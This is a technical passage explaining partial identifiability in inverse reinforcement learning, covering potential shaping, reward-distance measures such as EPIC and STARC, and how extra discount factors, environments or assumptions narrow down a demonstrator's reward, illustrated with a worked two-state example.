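The term c(x) is unknown but is the same for every response to a given prompt. Suppose tuning makes a polite reply four times as likely as before and a rude reply a quarter as likely. With β = 1, the polite reply's reward must have been higher than the rude reply's by log 16, about 2.8. Real training usually stops before it reaches the best trade-off, so an observer who relies on the formula may mistake the effects of incomplete training for features of the reward.

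## How much of a reward can behaviour reveal?

Even an observer who has unlimited demonstrations and knows exactly how the demonstrator chooses can usually narrow the reward down only to a set of candidates. This is called partial identifiability. The size of the set depends on the evidence, and whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer plans to use the reward.

### Ambiguity and tolerance

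Skalse and colleagues put the evidence and the intended use into one framework. Let f turn a reward into the evidence that an observer sees, such as the demonstrator's policy. Let g turn a reward into whatever the observer wants to compute, such as the best policy for a robot. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data will separate the two rewards. This ambiguity is harmless if, for every such pair:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

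In the two-state task, rewards of 1 and 2 per step in B both send the agent to B, so an observer who watches an optimal demonstrator and only wants a policy for the same task doesn't need to tell them apart. The difference matters if the observer wants to predict whether the demonstrator would accept a one-off penalty of 12 to leave A. Moving to B is worth 9 under the first reward and 18 under the second, so the demonstrator would accept the penalty only under the second.

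If two rewards give the same action values, they also give the same policy, because an agent works out its policy from its action values. Any ambiguity about the reward that remains when the action values are known therefore also remains when only the policy is known. Skalse and colleagues use this to compare sources of evidence without analysing particular algorithms. The limits they find apply to every IRL method that relies on the same evidence and behavioural model.

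### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known change that behaviour cannot reveal in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, published in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On each step, the agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Take Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5 in the two-state example:

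| State | Action | Leads to | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A | switch | B | 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | switch | A | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 | 9.1 | 4.1 |

The shaped reward produces the same behaviour as the original, although it seems to describe an agent that enjoys travelling to B and cares little about being there. In both states, the better action's value is still 0.9 higher than the other's, so an optimal agent still goes to B and stays, and a softmax agent with β = 1 still takes the better action 71% of the time.

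To prove that this always works, follow any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping terms:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later step. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. With finitely many states, Φ is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 and the total is −Φ(s₀). An agent cannot change its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

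The same argument applies from any state onwards, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, which leaves the Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that soft action values shift in the same way, which extends the result to the maximal causal entropy policy. If a task can end, Φ must be 0 in any final state, or the cancellation leaves a remainder that depends on where the agent finishes.

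Several of the odd-looking rewards from the earlier two-state example are shaped versions of the true reward. Adding a constant to every reward is shaping with the same potential in every state. The linear programme's answer of −1 for A and +1 for B is the true reward doubled and then lowered by 1. When β = 1, the log of a softmax policy is also a shaped version of the true reward, with the soft state values as the potential.

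### Other changes that can go unnoticed

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplication by a positive number can make an agent behave suboptimally in some environment. But an observer usually watches a demonstrator in only one environment, and Skalse and colleagues catalogue the many additional changes that can go unnoticed there.

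Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. It changes the behaviour of a softmax agent with a fixed β but not that of an optimal agent, as the earlier example of doubling the reward in B showed.

Redistribution over next states changes the reward for each outcome of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same. Suppose "switch" failed half the time. A reward of 3 for success and −3 for failure would have the same effect as a reward of 0 for both, because the Bellman equation uses only the average. Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that never happens.

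An optimality-preserving transformation keeps the best actions best and may change everything else. Formally, R′ is such a transformation of R if there is a function Ψ for which

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ) ≤ Ψ(s), summing over next states s′

with equality exactly when action a is optimal under R. Ψ is the optimal state value under the new reward. This makes it easy to construct examples: choose any Ψ, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that the two sides are equal, and give every other action less. With Ψ = 0 in both states, one result is a reward of 0 for leaving A and for staying in B, −1 for staying in A and −7 for leaving B. An optimal agent behaves as before. A softmax agent with β = 1 would now stay in B 99.9% of the time instead of 71%.

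### What each kind of evidence determines

Skalse and colleagues prove, for each kind of evidence, how ambiguous the reward function remains when the observer has unlimited data. Their theorems cover tasks with finitely many states and actions.

| Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Softmax policy, β known | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
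| Noisy comparisons of path fragments, β known | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths, β known | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of path fragments | Positive scaling and rewards of impossible transitions, and in some tasks much more |

The result for optimal policies assumes that the demonstrator takes each of the actions tied for best at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. This rules out the reward that is 0 everywhere, because all actions would then tie and the demonstrator would sometimes take each of them. For rewards that depend only on the state, the assumption tightens the condition in the two-state task from R(B) ≥ R(A) to R(B) > R(A).

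A softmax policy leaves exactly one potential per state undetermined, as a count of the unknowns in the two-state task shows. The task has four rewards, one for each action in each state, but the policy gives only two numbers, the log odds of the two actions in A and in B. Each fixes the difference between the action values in that state, but not their overall level. The two missing numbers are Φ(A) and Φ(B). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and to later work on IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have extended it to continuous states and actions.

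An observer who sees demonstrations rather than the policy learns only about the states that the demonstrator visits. A softmax demonstrator eventually tries every action and so reaches every reachable state, but an optimal demonstrator may not. If the demonstrator starts in B and never leaves, its demonstrations fit a reward of 1 per step in B, 0.95 for staying in A and 0 for leaving A. Under that reward, staying in B is optimal because it is worth 10, while leaving is worth 9.55. But an agent that starts in A and optimises the same reward would stay there, because staying is worth 9.5 and leaving is worth 9, and its return under the true reward would be 0.

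Comparisons, in which a person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, can reveal more than demonstrations. The usual model of noise is again a softmax, so the person is more likely to make a mistake when the two returns are close. If the pieces can be of any length, the observer can ask the person to compare a single step with no step. With β = 1, a person would prefer one step in B to no step 73% of the time, and the log of those odds is 1, which is the reward for that step.

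Error-free comparisons reveal less, because a person who always picks the better piece gives no sign of how much better it is. In a task that ends after one choice, suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average. If the 3 were 1.5, the safe action would be better, but all comparisons between outcomes would stay the same. Noise is useful here only because the observer knows its exact form. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on that assumption and on unlimited data.

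For an observer who wants an optimal policy in the same environment, every other source in the table is sufficient, provided that the evidence covers the states that matter. But practical learning algorithms often fall short of an optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. For example, starting in A, an agent that always stays earns 0 under the true reward, and one that always switches earns about 4.7. Under the reward with penalties of −1 and −7, they earn −10 and about −33, which reverses the ranking. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour fits both rewards, but a softmax demonstrator's would rule out the second, because it determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, which preserve the ranking of all policies.

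### When the environment changes

Suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "stay" now moves the agent to the other state and "switch" keeps it where it is. The true reward is still 1 for each step that starts in B. An observer who learned the shaped reward from the old environment and recorded it as a table of states and actions now gives it to a new agent.

| State | Action | Now leads to | True reward | Shaped reward |
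|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | B | 0 | 0 |
| A | switch | A | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | stay | A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | switch | B | 1 | −4 |

The agent now does best by choosing "switch" in A for ever, which earns 4.5 per step and 45 in total. Its true return is 0, although it could have earned 9 by moving to B and staying there. If it starts in B, it leaves at once.

In the original environment, the agent received the 4.5 for reaching B, and lower rewards in B then offset it. The table records the 4.5 as a reward for choosing "switch" in A. In the new environment that action does not lead to B, so the agent collects the 4.5 on every step and never receives the lower rewards that offset it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) identifies this as a general weakness of IRL, since a reward shaped by one environment may stop producing optimal behaviour in another.

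Recording the next state as well would not solve the problem. If the table gave 4.5 for any move from A to B, regardless of the action, the terms would cancel again and the agent would behave correctly. But the observer has never seen "stay" lead from A to B, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward for that transition.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that can depend on the next state. If an action's outcome probabilities differ even slightly between two environments, then for any average value you choose, some reward fits all the evidence from the first environment and gives the action that average in the second. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time in a simulator and 89% on a real robot. A reward of −10 for success and 90 for failure averages 0 in the simulator, exactly like a reward of 0 for both, but it averages 1 on the robot.

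The theorem shows that such rewards exist, not that a learning method would choose them. A method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to return −10 and 90 when 0 and 0 fit equally well. The case of the swapped actions is more worrying because its misleading rewards are of ordinary size. An observer who could safely assume that the reward depends only on the state would avoid that failure, since only a constant in the reward would remain unknown.

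### When the discounting changes

The discount factor appears in the formula for potential shaping, so a change to the reward that leaves one agent's behaviour the same can alter the behaviour of an agent that discounts differently. All the results so far assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses what an observer can infer from agents that discount in this way.

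The first difficulty is defining how such an agent behaves, because its preferences can change over time. In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit a step later is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A "resolute" agent keeps to its plan and exercises. A "naïve" agent buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" agent foresees this and never buys it. With exponential discounting, all three would behave identically.

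Skalse and Abate define a softmax version of each agent and prove that, for the naïve and sophisticated versions, behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. This form depends on the agent's discounting, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the reward with a different discount function.

For example, suppose a person with k = 1 can take a reward of 1.8 now and finish, or enter a room for 0 now and receive 4 on the next and last step. Entering is worth 4/2 = 2, so the person slightly prefers it. If entering instead gives 2.5 and the last step gives −1, entering is still worth 2.5 − 1/2 = 2, so the person behaves the same way. An agent with γ = 0.9 values entering at 3.6 under the first reward function, so it enters the room, but at only 1.6 under the second, so it takes the 1.8.

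The general result covers nearly all tasks that are guaranteed to end. If the demonstrator's discounting over the first step differs from γ, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the demonstrator but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. An observer can't distinguish the two rewards from this behaviour, even if they know exactly how the demonstrator discounts. The result also applies to a demonstrator who discounts exponentially with a discount factor other than γ.

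The ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to predict the same person's behaviour in the same setting. It matters for an assistant that tries to serve a person's long-term interests without copying their impatience, because the behaviour does not determine what the assistant should do. Again, the proof shows only that a misleading reward exists, not how often a learning method would return one.

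### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers who test IRL methods often know the true reward and want to know how close the learned one is to it. The numerical difference between the two is a misleading measure. In the two-state example, the shaped reward differs from the original by as much as 5 but produces the same behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a very small reward and its negative are almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

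The traditional way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and see how well the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward fails this test if the training fails, and that a bad reward can pass it. Suppose the user prefers A to B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and looks perfect until A becomes unavailable, when it chooses C over B.

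Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which compares rewards directly. It first removes any potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of ( γR(s′, b, y) − R(s, b, y) − γR(x, b, y) )

The average is over random states x and y and a random action b. Raising the potential of a state changes R and the average by opposite amounts, so the shaping cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and computes

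distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores positive scaling. In the two-state task, with uniform averages, the original and shaped rewards both become 0.45 for transitions that end in B and −0.45 for those that end in A. The distance is 0. If the comparison instead uses the transitions of the swapped environment, the shaped table of states and actions has a correlation of −1 with the true reward, and the distance is 1.

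The choice of transitions therefore matters. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, provided the chosen transitions include those the optimal agents would encounter. They tested this in a maze where an agent had to go round a wall to reach a goal, and the test maze had the wall in a different place. Returns closer to 0 are better.

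| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, mixed behaviour | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
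| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two rewards from adversarial IRL were far from the true reward, and new agents trained on them did badly even in the original maze. Yet the policies learned alongside those rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in that maze, about as good as an agent trained on the true reward. Evidently, a policy can behave well during IRL even when the reward learned with it can't be used to train a new agent to behave the same way.

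Gleave and colleagues designed the "mirage" reward to make their own method give a misleading result. It matches the true reward except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so the measured distance between the two rewards was only 0.02. Mixing in an expert's behaviour, which gets past the wall, raised the distance to 0.40.

Later authors found other weaknesses in EPIC. Its averages include transitions that cannot happen, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward may be very inaccurate on these because it had no training data for them. The paper proposes replacing EPIC with DARD, a distance that uses the environment's transition probabilities. In the *STARC* paper, Skalse and colleagues add that EPIC does not remove redistribution of reward over next states, and that its guarantee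 can be weak when the returns of different policies vary little compared with the size of the rewards.

Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), removes shaping and redistribution together. One version picks any fixed policy π and computes

c(R)(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( R(s, a, s′) + γV_π(s′) − V_π(s) ), summing over next states s′

This is how much better action a is than following π. For the coin-tossing policy in the two-state task, whose values are 4.5 in A and 5.5 in B, it is 0.45 for actions that lead to B and −0.45 for actions that lead to A. The shaped reward gives the same four numbers. To compare two rewards, the method divides each one's numbers by their overall size, which removes scaling, and measures the ordinary distance between the results.

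Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The distance also bounds the worst possible loss from above and below, so a small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some pair of policies would produce a large one. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, this version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

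The guarantees hold only for finite tasks and for one environment at a time. For a simulated robot arm with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance between rewards from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the correct distance was 0, although the copy still ranked closer to the true reward than the other rewards they tried.

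These distances also need a reference reward to compare with. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as most suitable for data sets that include the true reward, which researchers rarely have for human preferences. Gleave and colleagues suggest that without a reference reward, researchers could check whether rewards learned by different methods or from different data agree. Agreement would be weak evidence if the methods all used the same demonstrations, since they would lack the same information.

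## What further evidence narrows the reward down?

Observing a softmax demonstrator in one environment with one discount factor determines its reward only up to a potential, which is one unknown number for each state. This is because the demonstrator's choices do not separate the immediate reward from the value of the next state. An observer can separate the two by watching behaviour under the same reward in a different environment or with a different discount factor, or by assuming something about the reward in advance.

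### Two discount factors

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the maximal causal entropy policy, with rewards written as R(s, a). They first prove that an observer who knows the policy can pick any state values v, and that exactly one reward then produces both that policy and those values:

R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summing over next states s′

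Choosing a different v is the same as applying potential shaping, as Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators who share a reward but have different discount factors or act in different environments. They prove in their main theorem that if the two situations differ enough, at most one reward fits both demonstrators, up to a constant. The constant stays unknown because it never affects behaviour.

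The two-state example shows why two discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, are enough. Suppose two rewards both fit the behaviour under both. Their difference must then be a shaping term under γ₁, with some potential Φ, and also a shaping term under γ₂, with some potential Ψ:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = γ₂Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), for every transition from s to s′

| Transition | Equation |
|---|---|
| A to A | γ₁Φ(A) − Φ(A) = γ₂Ψ(A) − Ψ(A) |
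| A to B | γ₁Φ(B) − Φ(A) = γ₂Ψ(B) − Ψ(A) |
| B to B | γ₁Φ(B) − Φ(B) = γ₂Ψ(B) − Ψ(B) |
| B to A | γ₁Φ(A) − Φ(B) = γ₂Ψ(A) − Ψ(B) |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives γ₁ΔΦ = γ₂ΔΨ, where ΔΦ = Φ(B) − Φ(A) and ΔΨ = Ψ(B) − Ψ(A). Subtracting the third from the second gives ΔΦ = ΔΨ. Together these give (γ₁ − γ₂)ΔΦ = 0, so Φ(A) = Φ(B) whenever the discount factors differ. The two rewards can then differ only by a constant.

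The observer can also solve for the reward directly. Suppose a second demonstrator has γ = 0.5 and the same reward and β = 1 as the first. This demonstrator takes the better action 62% of the time, compared with 71% for the first. The log of each policy gives the difference in return between any two plans, so the observer can compare moving from A to B for good with staying in A for ever. Moving is better by 9 when γ = 0.9 and by 1 when γ = 0.5. Let x be the extra reward for "switch" over "stay" in A, and z the extra reward for staying in B over staying in A. Then:

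x + 9z = 9

x + z = 1

The only solution is x = 0 and z = 1, which is the true reward. The shaped reward of 0, 4.5, 0.5 and −4 has x = 4.5 and z = 0.5, so it satisfies the first equation but not the second. Under that reward, the second demonstrator would choose B 92% of the time. The same comparison starting from B gives the remaining reward.

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a random task with 10 states and 5 actions. When they used only the policy for γ = 0.95, their fitted rewards reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors. They gave the algorithm the exact policies, so the test does not show how well it works with limited data.

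The method assumes that the two demonstrators have the same reward. If the second one valued B at 2 per step, the second equation would become x + z = 2, and the solution would be x = 1.125 and z = 0.875. Neither demonstrator has that reward, but it fits both exactly, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the data. The observer must also know both discount factors. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* takes the discount factor as given, because estimating it from choices requires further assumptions or data.

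### A second environment

A second environment can take the place of a second discount factor. Take the world in which the two actions swap effects, and keep γ = 0.9 in both worlds. If two rewards fit the behaviour in both, then:

- "stay" in A: γΦ(A) − Φ(A) = γΨ(B) − Ψ(A)
- "switch" in A: γΦ(B) − Φ(A) = γΨ(A) − Ψ(A)
- "stay" in B: γΦ(B) − Φ(B) = γΨ(A) − Ψ(B)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives ΔΦ = −ΔΨ, and subtracting the third from the second gives ΔΦ = ΔΨ. Both differences must be 0, so again only a constant remains undetermined. The shaped reward is easy to rule out here because, in the swapped world, a demonstrator with the true reward still chooses B 71% of the time, while one with the shaped reward would do so about 0.03% of the time.

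Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement that two environments "differ enough" into a test that a computer can run. Each environment gives a formula for R(s, a) in terms of its own unknown state values. Setting the two formulas equal produces one linear equation for each state and action. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and stack the blocks for all the actions into one matrix. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if

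rank of the stacked blocks [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ] = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. There are 2|S| unknown values, and the missing 1 is the constant. If only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to stacking the differences between the first action's table and each of the others and checking that the result has rank |S| − 1. In the two-state example, the only such difference has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its rank is 1, so the example passes.

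Many tasks meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all 100 pairs had the required rank of 35. A gridworld with 100 states also met the condition when they changed either the discount factor or the amount of random movement.

Demonstrations cannot fully identify the reward if the task's state includes an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state, such as the weather. A demonstrator may enjoy sunny days, but this preference adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so no number of demonstrators can reveal it.

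Passing the test does not guarantee a precise answer. Suppose the observer overestimates the second demonstrator's advantage from moving to B by 0.1. The estimate of x is then wrong by 0.11 if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 0.99 if they are 0.9 and 0.89, because the two equations are nearly the same. Errors in the transition probabilities can also change the matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test for estimated transition probabilities. It requires the matrix to be further from losing rank than the errors could account for.

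### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments can learn a reward even from an optimal demonstrator. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume such a demonstrator, with a reward that depends only on the state. They accept that the reward's scale and additive constant will stay unknown, so they set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1.

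If the observer can set any transition probabilities, their algorithm has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states by elimination. Pair up the states, and in each pair let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state, as in the two-state example. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.
2. Place every other state on the scale with gambles. Let the agent choose between staying in the state for ever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. If it stays, the state's reward is at least p. Adjust p and repeat.

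Suppose a third state, C, has a reward of 0.6. The agent stays in C when p = 0.5 but gambles when p = 0.75 and when p = 0.625, so the reward lies between 0.5 and 0.625. Each further environment halves the range for all the states at once. With 100 states, about 21 environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

Few observers have that much control. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but cannot make a mouse jump from one corner to another. When the observer can choose only from a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment that would rule out the most remaining reward functions in the worst case. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as many.

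They tested an approximate version on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of 100 mazes, which is too large to tell squares with a reward of 1 from squares with 0. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also has the learner choose environments one after another, and contrasts this with earlier methods that ask the demonstrator for more demonstrations in particular states.

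### Fixing one action's reward

Economists often have data from only one environment, so they usually narrow the reward down by assuming that one reference action, such as not buying anything, has a reward of 0 in every state. They call this a normalisation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that fixing each state's average reward under any reference policy works equally well. If a separate data set records rewards under that policy, the observer can estimate these averages instead of assuming them.

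A false normalisation can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give bad predictions. In the two-state example, assuming that "stay" has a reward of 0 gives rewards of 9 and −9 for switching. Suppose an economist uses these rewards to predict what would happen if the demonstrator became more impatient and γ fell from 0.9 to 0.5. The demonstrator would actually choose B less often, 62% of the time instead of 71%, but the economist would predict an increase to 99%. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a 2014 finding by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki that false normalisations bias predictions about the effects of changes in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, and can even reverse the sign of an effect.

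Other predictions don't depend on which candidate reward is correct. According to *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026), a model can determine a quantity only if that quantity is the same across all sets of unknowns that are equivalent under the model. Percentage changes in welfare usually fail this test because they depend on where zero is set, just as a rise from 1°C to 11°C is 1,000% in Celsius but 3.6% in kelvins. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) point out in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that a prediction can be identified even when the model is not. For example, a fixed tax on switching lowers the reward for switching by the same known amount under every candidate reward. The candidates remain shaped versions of one another, so they all predict the same response.

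This reasoning can fail when several firms compete. A tax changes how rivals behave, and their behaviour affects a firm's future just as the transition probabilities do. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, reports that data on dynamic choices give a single answer for only a narrow set of predictions, so it studies how much can be learned from the data about the others.

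### Assuming that only the state matters

If the reward depends only on the state, one softmax demonstrator in one environment can be enough. Rolland and colleagues note that this requires the same rank condition as the case with two discount factors. The two-state example meets this condition, and the observer recovers a reward that is 1 higher in B than in A.

An observer can sometimes tell from the data that it is wrong to assume the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues give a system of equations that has a solution only if some state-only reward fits the policy. In the two-state example, there is a solution only if the demonstrator chooses B equally often from both states. A demonstrator who lost 0.5 reward for each switch would choose B less often from A than from B, so the observer would know that the assumption was wrong.

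But a demonstrator whose actual reward was the shaped one would also pass this check, because it behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0 and 1. The observer would then predict that the demonstrator chooses B 71% of the time in the swapped world, when the correct figure is 0.03%.

### Deadlines and changing rewards

A deadline can also separate immediate from future rewards, provided that the reward stays the same over time. Suppose a demonstrator starts in A, has two steps left and receives no reward afterwards. On the last step only immediate rewards matter. In each state the demonstrator chooses "stay" and "switch" equally often, so both actions must give the same reward there. On the first step it moves to B 71% of the time. The log odds are 0.9, so being in B for the last step must be worth 0.9/γ = 1 more than being in A. Together, the two steps determine the reward up to a constant.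 Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps and its possible routes divide the time among the states in enough different ways.

In this two-step task, however, a constant reward can explain any behaviour. If the demonstrator's preferences changed between the steps, the observer would not notice and would infer the wrong reward.

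Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, allow the reward to change but look for a simple pattern in the changes. One method assumes changes are rare. It works backwards from the end, extends each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, and then starts a new period. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes.

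The true reward may have changed more often than the method detects, especially if the data are limited. In a gridworld with five changes over 50 steps, the method found all five from 8 million demonstrations, but on average only 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. An observer with little data could therefore mistake shifting preferences for stable ones.

Their other method assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted mixture of the same few unknown features (a low-rank assumption). They tested it on a demonstrator whose rewards for visiting "home" and "water" varied over time. They then trained new agents on the inferred rewards in two altered gridworlds and scored each agent by how well its policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. Scores closer to 0 are better.

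| Source of the reward | Gridworld with added walls | Gridworld with "sticky" squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Maximum entropy, constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The maximum entropy method did worse even though it had the true features, which suggests that wrongly assuming a constant reward hurt its performance. The test favoured the low-rank method because the true reward was a mixture of two features. If a reward had many independent parts, a search for the simplest mixture could merge or omit some of them.

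### Learning enough to act in a new environment

An observer who wants to train an agent for a new environment may not need to identify the reward completely, because every reward that fits the observed demonstrators may give the best softmax policy there. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens exactly when watching another demonstrator in the new environment would not narrow the reward down any further.

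They express this as another rank test. Let M be the stacked matrix for the environments already observed, and M⁺ the same matrix with the new environment added. Transfer is guaranteed if and only if

rank(M⁺) = rank(M) + |S|

The new environment adds |S| unknown state values, and its equations must add only enough rank to determine them. Any further rank would mean that the new environment depends on a part of the reward that the observer has not learned.

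The weather illustrates the difference between the two goals. The observer never learns how much the demonstrator enjoys sunshine. This doesn't matter if the new environment differs only in its weather, but it would if the agent could move somewhere sunnier.

Rolland and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a random wind pushed the agent around. Demonstrators who had experienced different wind patterns could not reveal the full reward, and those added after the fourth revealed nothing more about it. The inferred reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a new wind pattern.

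They found the same in a standard economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Two firms facing different amounts of randomness gave a matrix of rank 552, but identifying the reward required a rank of 799. The evidence was still enough to predict investment when productivity shocks were more than ten times as large. To recover the reward, they had to assume it was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and new investment.

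Two demonstrators with different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough for transfer to a new discount factor. This holds if the environment has an action that can come before or after any other without changing where the agent is likely to end up. An action that always leaves the state unchanged, such as "stay" in the two-state example, meets this condition in any task.

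## What if the observer is wrong about how the agent chooses?

An agent's behaviour depends on what it wants and how it decides what to do. To infer what the agent wants, IRL has to assume how it decides. That assumption is rarely correct for people, and behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous even when it is. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A simpler explanation is that the student underestimated how long the work would take.

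### Pairs of planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner p as the demonstrator's way of turning a reward R into a policy p(R). The planner includes every bias, mistake and shortcut. The behavioural model f is the observer's guess at p. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without that guess, even if the observer knows exactly what the demonstrator would do in every state.

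Without some assumption about p, the observer can infer nothing about R. For any reward there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example always leaves A and stays in B. At least four explanations fit:

| Planner | How it chooses | A reward that fits | What an agent optimising that reward would do |
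|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Highest return | 1 per step in B, 0 in A | Move to B and stay |
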